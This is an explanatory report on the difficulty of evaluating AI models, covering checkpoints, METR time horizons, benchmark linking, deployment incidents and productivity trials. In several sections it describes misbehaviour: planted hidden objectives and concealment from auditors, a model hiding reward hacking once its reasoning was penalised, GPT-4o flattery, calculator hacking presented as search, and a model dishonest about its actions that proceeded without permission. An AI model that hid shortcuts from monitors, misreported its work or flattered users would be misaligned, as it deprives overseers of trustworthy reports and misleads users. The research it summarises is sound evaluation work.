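Checkpoints let developers test a model while it is still training. If a problem shows up in the third week, they can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data. A series of checkpoints also shows when a behaviour appeared. One example is the tenfold rise in evaluation awareness that FAR.AI's speaker described. Anyone who had tested only the early checkpoint would have concluded that the model hardly ever recognised a test.

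A checkpoint can also make a model look worse than it is. Training programs adjust the weights in large steps at first and in smaller ones towards the end, and the loss drops as the steps shrink. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) relied partly on losses from the middle of runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that made these forecasts popular. They advised developers with ten times the computation to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues identified the mid-run losses as one cause of this advice and found that the model and the amount of text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. In the two years between the papers, companies trained several very large models on too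 little text.

Post-training then changes much of what testers measured in the base model. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it rated 70% likely were right. On a set of MMLU questions, the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 points after.

More pretraining can improve a base model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared two checkpoints of a small Olmo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after the same fine-tuning it scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The paper found that longer pretraining makes a network more sensitive to later changes in its weights, so fine-tuning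 does more damage to what it has learned. Detecting this effect required fine-tuning both checkpoints, which takes longer than testing them as they are.

### Models trained to have a flaw

Neither small models nor checkpoints show whether testers would notice a hidden problem, because nobody knows in advance which problems exist. Researchers therefore train models with a known flaw and check whether other people or their tools can find it. Anthropic used ten such models to check its auditing tool Bloom, but the models' quirks were not hard to see in conversation.

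Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) hid the flaw more carefully in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and attributed them to the scoring systems used in training. They taught the model about these biases through made-up research documents, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit others on the list, which suggested that it was aiming at high scores in general. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit this when asked.

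Four teams had three days to investigate a model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim by searching the data, questioning the model and examining activity inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the aim. Most outside evaluators have roughly the fourth team's access when they test a model before release. But only one team in the study had that access, so the study can't show how often such teams would fail.

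The success rate of a detection method also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated them with various tools. It had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than with models trained on examples of it. Extra training against confessing made the task harder still. Some tools that performed well on their own didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them.

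Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own results in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its researchers had trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and a simple statistical test of the network's internal activity separated bad responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly. They cautioned that the behaviour might have been so easy to detect because it was planted artificially. A flaw that develops by itself over months of training could be much harder to detect with this kind of test, or even undetectable.

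### A penalty on written reasoning

Google ran an experiment of this sort by accident. Developers usually penalise reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend, such as editing a test instead of fixing the program. In one Google training run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking one.

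Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Judging by the words alone would have made the penalty look effective. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

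If the typical features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start.

In a comparable run, the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring system, and the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

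Running more copies of a finished model could not have revealed this, because copies show only what the model does now. Each test of how a change in the reward alters a model over thousands of training steps takes another training run. The run that Google analysed was itself a proxy, since it was small and not part of any product. The effect probably goes in the same direction in larger models, because a reward that penalises a visible sign of a behaviour creates the same incentive at any model size, but its strength may well differ.

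### Changing one thing at a time

Unlike the two Google runs, which differed mainly in one respect, two generations of a commercial model differ in nearly everything, including size, data, rewards, post-training and usually the harness. Testers can measure an improvement in the new model, but they can rarely tell which change caused it.

Developers can at least hold the test constant, starting with the harness, which can matter more than the model. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own interface. A developer who compared an old model's standard score with a new model's adapted score would credit the new model with up to 37 points that came from the harness. Using the standard harness for both is more consistent, but it can underrate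 the model it suits less.

Old tests also run out of questions that new models get wrong. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score higher. An improvement that would once have added ten points to the score might now add one or none.

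A new test solves this problem only if testers can also run it on the old models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still better than any other model in October 2026 at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. According to Cheng, nobody knew about this ability when the model was released because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Testers could measure it later because the model was still available. But companies withdraw many old models, and the oldest can't use the tools in a modern harness.

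### METR's time horizons on three sets of tasks

METR has had all of these difficulties with its time-horizon estimates, the longest-running comparison of AI agents across generations. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks, and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the previous version in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The new set has 228 tasks, and the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

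METR changed its harness at the same time as its tasks, so it ran several models in both harnesses to separate the two effects. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes in the old harness to 78 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons in either harness. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the choice of tasks and from chance.

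Some of those changes were large. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. Progress looked faster because estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones.

| Models released | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
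| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old figures. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Extending the trend by a year gives very different forecasts for the three rows, and the choice of starting year affects the result more than the change of tasks does.

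### The uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1, the new set of tasks, as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a difference equal to nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

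The interval is so wide partly because even a large change in the time horizon has little effect on the expected success rate for the longest tasks in the set, which take a person about 30 hours. The results for Opus 4.6 imply a slope β of about 0.6 in the time horizon formula. At that slope, the model should succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks if its time horizon is 12 hours and 47% if it is 24 hours, a difference of about one success in ten tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

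In March 2026, METR analysed how much the estimate also depends on the statistical method. Correcting a mistake in the fitting method had just lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Worse performance on very easy tasks can therefore produce a longer time horizon, because those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so that it falls to one half at a longer task length.

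Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar work elsewhere, so the improvement may well be genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a comparison of two generations.

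The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in any list of noisy estimates are likely to include some overestimates, which would make the best models look better than they are. METR's tentative correction for this lowers those models' time horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

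A shortage of long tasks is also why METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model with a longer horizon fails more than half the time only on tasks between its horizon and 30 hours long, and the task set has few of these.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR needed tasks of 40, 80 or 160 hours. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one successful completion of a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find an experienced programmer who was available for a month.

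In November, Kinniment and colleagues released an update that added much longer tasks, many with estimated rather than measured human completion times. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is between the two faster rates in version 1.1.

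Newsroom America writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. Comparing the new figure of 3.6 months with four would make the pace seem hardly changed since March 2025, while comparing it with seven would make the pace seem to have nearly doubled. Either comparison would be between figures for different periods and different tasks.

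In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20. A working week is about 40 hours, so the new estimates are near the top of Cotra's range and at least twice the extrapolated figure, though they are based on a different set of tasks.

The rate of progress seems better established than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the time horizons are too long by the same factor, the time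 between doublings doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change it, for instance if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may come from the tasks rather than from faster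 improvement in the models.

### Linking models that took different tests

No single benchmark covers both GPT-3 and GPT-6. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

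score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of *A*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

If an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark and a newer model scores 73%, the newer model is 1 unit more able when *s* is 1. If the newer model scores 50% on a harder benchmark and the latest model scores 73%, the latest model is 1 unit above the newer one and 2 above the old one, even though the old and latest models never took the same test. The formula predicts that the latest model would score 88% on the old benchmark.

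This example depends entirely on the model in the middle. If its developer had trained it specially for the harder benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and the estimate of the latest model's ability would be too low. Epoch AI links many models and benchmarks, so one distorted score matters less, but developers often train models specially for popular benchmarks, which can bias many links at once.

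A single overall score also hides differences between kinds of ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee puts Astra first overall with 166 points, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scored 170, a record at the time. On software benchmarks alone, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The overall ranking would have misled a company that wanted a coding agent.

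Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, which also applies to time horizons. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a point on an AI index always stands for the same amount of ability. Claims that progress is exponential or slowing down may therefore describe only the scale. The objection weakens arguments from the shape of a curve but not rankings, since a model that beats another on nearly every benchmark is more able on any reasonable scale.

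The choice of benchmarks also affects the shape. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures on which progress sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately concentrated on them. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

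Some forecasters estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured by fitting a line between index scores and known time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Different ways of fitting METR's curve change the 80% figure by a factor of about two, so they explain little of this gap. More of it probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a checkable result, while a task inside a company often depends on colleagues, old decisions and unwritten preferences. Naam's comparison is therefore a good argument against treating a time horizon as the length of job an employer can hand to a model, but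 it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI made the same comparison by giving six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

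## What only deployment has shown

Epoch AI could try new models on its own work as soon as it had access to them. A developer usually has to release a model to learn how it behaves in everyone else's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of faults they missed in testing and discovered through users. Some took two days to notice and others took weeks.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

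OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. By the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT was using the model, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes separately, combines them into a single model and then evaluates that model for launch.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored prompts rather than live users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who still had the old one.

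Expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, were less happy. Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of this pointed clearly to flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

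OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had shown that something was wrong. The model praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

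In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it had a fuller diagnosis, which it presented as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time.

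The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing the new reward had trained the model to produce. Users tend to rate agreeable answers well, and the test counted good ratings as success. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and led to the same decision. In an ordinary canary release, by contrast, a fault raises the error rate, which stops the release.

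A rating also covers only one answer, so it can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. One encouraging reply to someone thinking of quitting a job may do no damage, but the same encouragement every evening for a month could persuade them to quit. OpenAI admits that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, while the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

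Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give the testers' impressions more weight. The testers had judged the model correctly before the launch, so OpenAI could have avoided this failure without learning anything new from the public.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

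A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Its answers depend on the serving system, the machines and software that direct requests to running copies of the model and compute each word. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, each of which needs its own adjustments. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this system that overlapped in August and September 2025.

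| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs | Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

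Users began to complain in early August, when the routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th. Anthropic was already investigating, but it did not immediately connect the rise to such a routine change.

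A benchmark could hardly have detected the routing fault in its first weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, the score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. By Miller's calculation, an evaluation would need nearly 14,000 questions to detect a drop that small. The real drop was probably even smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because once a request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the period, while others noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

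The word-selection fault came from a bug that a workaround had been hiding. Anthropic's engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after finding a related error. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. It was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which calculations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

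Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group of users first, and its engineers also make spot checks, but neither revealed the faults in time. Its privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis, because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported. On 12 September the company announced in its public incident log that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

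The company then developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of the serving system. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. Testing on a separate, correctly configured machine provides a lot of information about the weights but can't detect a misdirected request.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Half a year later Anthropic was again slow to diagnose a problem, this time in Claude Code. Two of the causes were the bug that repeatedly erased the model's reasoning and the instruction that limited its text to 25 words between actions. The earliest cause was a deliberate change on 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because at the high setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

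In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, it restored the high default. The tests may well have been accurate, but Anthropic had misjudged whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits, and it learned this from their complaints.

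Testing missed the bug that erased the model's reasoning because it appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Many people take a lunch break in the middle of a job, but automated tests usually run without such long pauses. The faulty change was meant to solve a problem with these idle sessions. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that a user who returned to a session of 900,000 tokens after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a subscription's limit with one message (InfoQ, 2026).

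The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. It reversed the last of the three changes on 20 April, 47 days after making the first. Many employees had been using a version built for testing new features, and the company has since decided that more of them should use the exact public version. It also promised to release gradually any change that might make the model less capable.

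Anthropic later had two of its models review the code containing the erasing bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review may therefore catch some faults that have until now needed users to find them. It would not have helped Anthropic choose the default setting, because the code does not show how long customers are willing to wait.

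These accounts are a biased sample, because a company has little reason to write a post-mortem about a fault it caught in time. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These are faults of behaviour, like GPT-4o's flattery, but this time OpenAI acted on them before release.

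### Trials that move at the speed of people

Complaints arrive quickly because users volunteer them, but complaints can't show whether people do better work with a model than without it. Researchers need a controlled trial to find that out, and the trial can only go as fast as its participants work.

The best-known trial of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI makes programmers faster. METR recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

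The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had saved them time, so their own reports would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect. The trial covers only experts in large projects that they know well, and a newcomer to the same code might benefit more.

The work took from February to June 2025, and the paper appeared in July. By then Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models. Readers who wanted to know whether the latest tools slowed programmers down had to guess how much difference the new models made.

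METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable.

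Developers had become used to AI, which caused problems for the trial. An increasing number refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One said AI could finish some of these tasks in 2 hours instead of 20, which would have counted as a 90% time saving had the developer submitted them. Another participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

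METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its figures probably understate the gain, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the gain's size. More participants of the same kind would have narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

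Surveys are quicker. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked mainly how much more value they produced, since AI may change which tasks people take on as well as how fast they finish them. But the first trial gives good reason to distrust people's reports of their own gains. METR's later pilot study avoided part of the recruitment problem in another way, by having every participant use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so that nobody had to agree to work without AI.

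Trials of risk have the same problem with time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people attended a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, had AI models and the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the main series of tasks.

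Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available at the start of the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, and participants could switch to either. The result therefore describes a mixture of models, mostly the older ones. Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst that the newest models might do.

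The trial ran for eight weeks, but according to METR (2026), a team of four worked on it for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and finding participants. It cost $1.9 million, not much more than some collections of biology test questions, and skilled organisers were harder to find than funding. A second trial could reuse much of this preparation, but the laboratory sessions would still take weeks.

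METR proposes that companies stop trying to fit such trials into the days or weeks before a launch. They would instead test each model with quick benchmarks, and about twice a year a separate trial would check whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. Until the next trial, the public would be using models that had passed only the benchmarks. METR accepts this only where a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. A trial every six months is also too slow if the likely harm in the meantime is unacceptable.

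### Trying a model on some of its users

Companies have several ways to get evidence from real use sooner, including giving a few people early access to a model. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI planned an opt-in phase for users who want to comment directly. Unlike a thumbs-up, a written comment can describe a problem that the company never thought to measure. But volunteers and company staff are not typical users, so a trial among them can miss what happens when someone lonely or angry talks to the model every day.

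An A/B test uses more ordinary users and can be very fast. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 5% of the old model's answers and 5.2% of the new one's. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, the company needs about 190,000 answers from each model, ideally each from a different user, to detect the difference reliably. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have collected these answers in a day from 1% of them.

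How quickly an A/B test gives results depends on what the company measures. If it wants to know whether people make better decisions after a month with the new model, it has to wait a month, however many people take part. It also has to find a measure of good decisions, which is much harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An A/B test exposes some users to whatever is wrong with the new model, so companies run safety tests first.

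Companies can also learn from past conversations. OpenAI studied 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It automatically removed names and account details, had a language model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and published only overall rates. The study included only users who let the company improve its models with their data, and it left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat and would not reflect a fault that appears mainly when people upload documents.

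### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The same conversations can help predict how a model will behave before its release. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed the openings of past conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared their predictions with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the results.

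They first checked whether replay could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's conventional test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the same 13, no better than guessing. With so few cases, replay's true accuracy could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly 100%.

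The rates were harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15, which is close enough to tell a rare problem from a common one.

For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that nothing would change did almost as well as replay. Replay was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 since GPT-5.2, and for most of those the old rate was the better guess. Replay was closer for 8 of the other 11. These larger changes matter most for a decision about release, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, because a large predicted increase might be an error in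 the simulation.

One very large error concerned calculator hacking, a habit of some OpenAI models in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The habit first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated audit detected it when the researchers later replayed conversations with that model, so replay would have revealed it before release.

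The main cause was a slight difference in how the test system generated replies, not a change in what users asked. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in the live product. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference. As with Anthropic's server faults, good evidence about a set of weights was a poor guide to the product people were using.

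Models seem to treat replayed conversations as real. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, often recognising them from exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the files and websites they used have changed since. An unreleased agent also can't safely act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent. Another model then judged which of two sessions was real, and an error rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. At first it mistook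 the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to some services.

Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were correct about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. An evaluator with a week of access could run such a test without seeing any private data, but would mostly learn how a new model handles old questions.

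OpenAI's recent conversations also go out of date as people find new uses for more capable models. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. OpenAI recommends using the newest conversations available.

OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times on the first day.

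## Training time and the pace of AI development

A fault in a model's weights, such as GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins, usually remains until someone trains the model further or replaces it. The length of a training run therefore limits how soon developers can act on much of what they learn from tests and users, and how soon they can see whether the fix worked.

### How long a training run takes

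Epoch AI has collected training times for notable models released since 2010, with the newest entry dating from July 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 15 days and GPT-4 in 95. Google took 100 days to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta took 89 for Llama 3.1-405B, and xAI took 90 for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but slightly less time, so xAI must have used far more computing power.

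Training time for the largest language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. Longer training runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

This can't go on forever. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives more days of training, and a late start gives better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate *g*, the value of a run that lasts *L* years is proportional to

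*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and the computing power a dollar buys 1.35 times. So *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the inputs allows anything from 6 to 14 months. If runs kept lengthening at the old rate, the largest would reach this limit around May 2027, give or take two years.

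### Why new models appear more often than that

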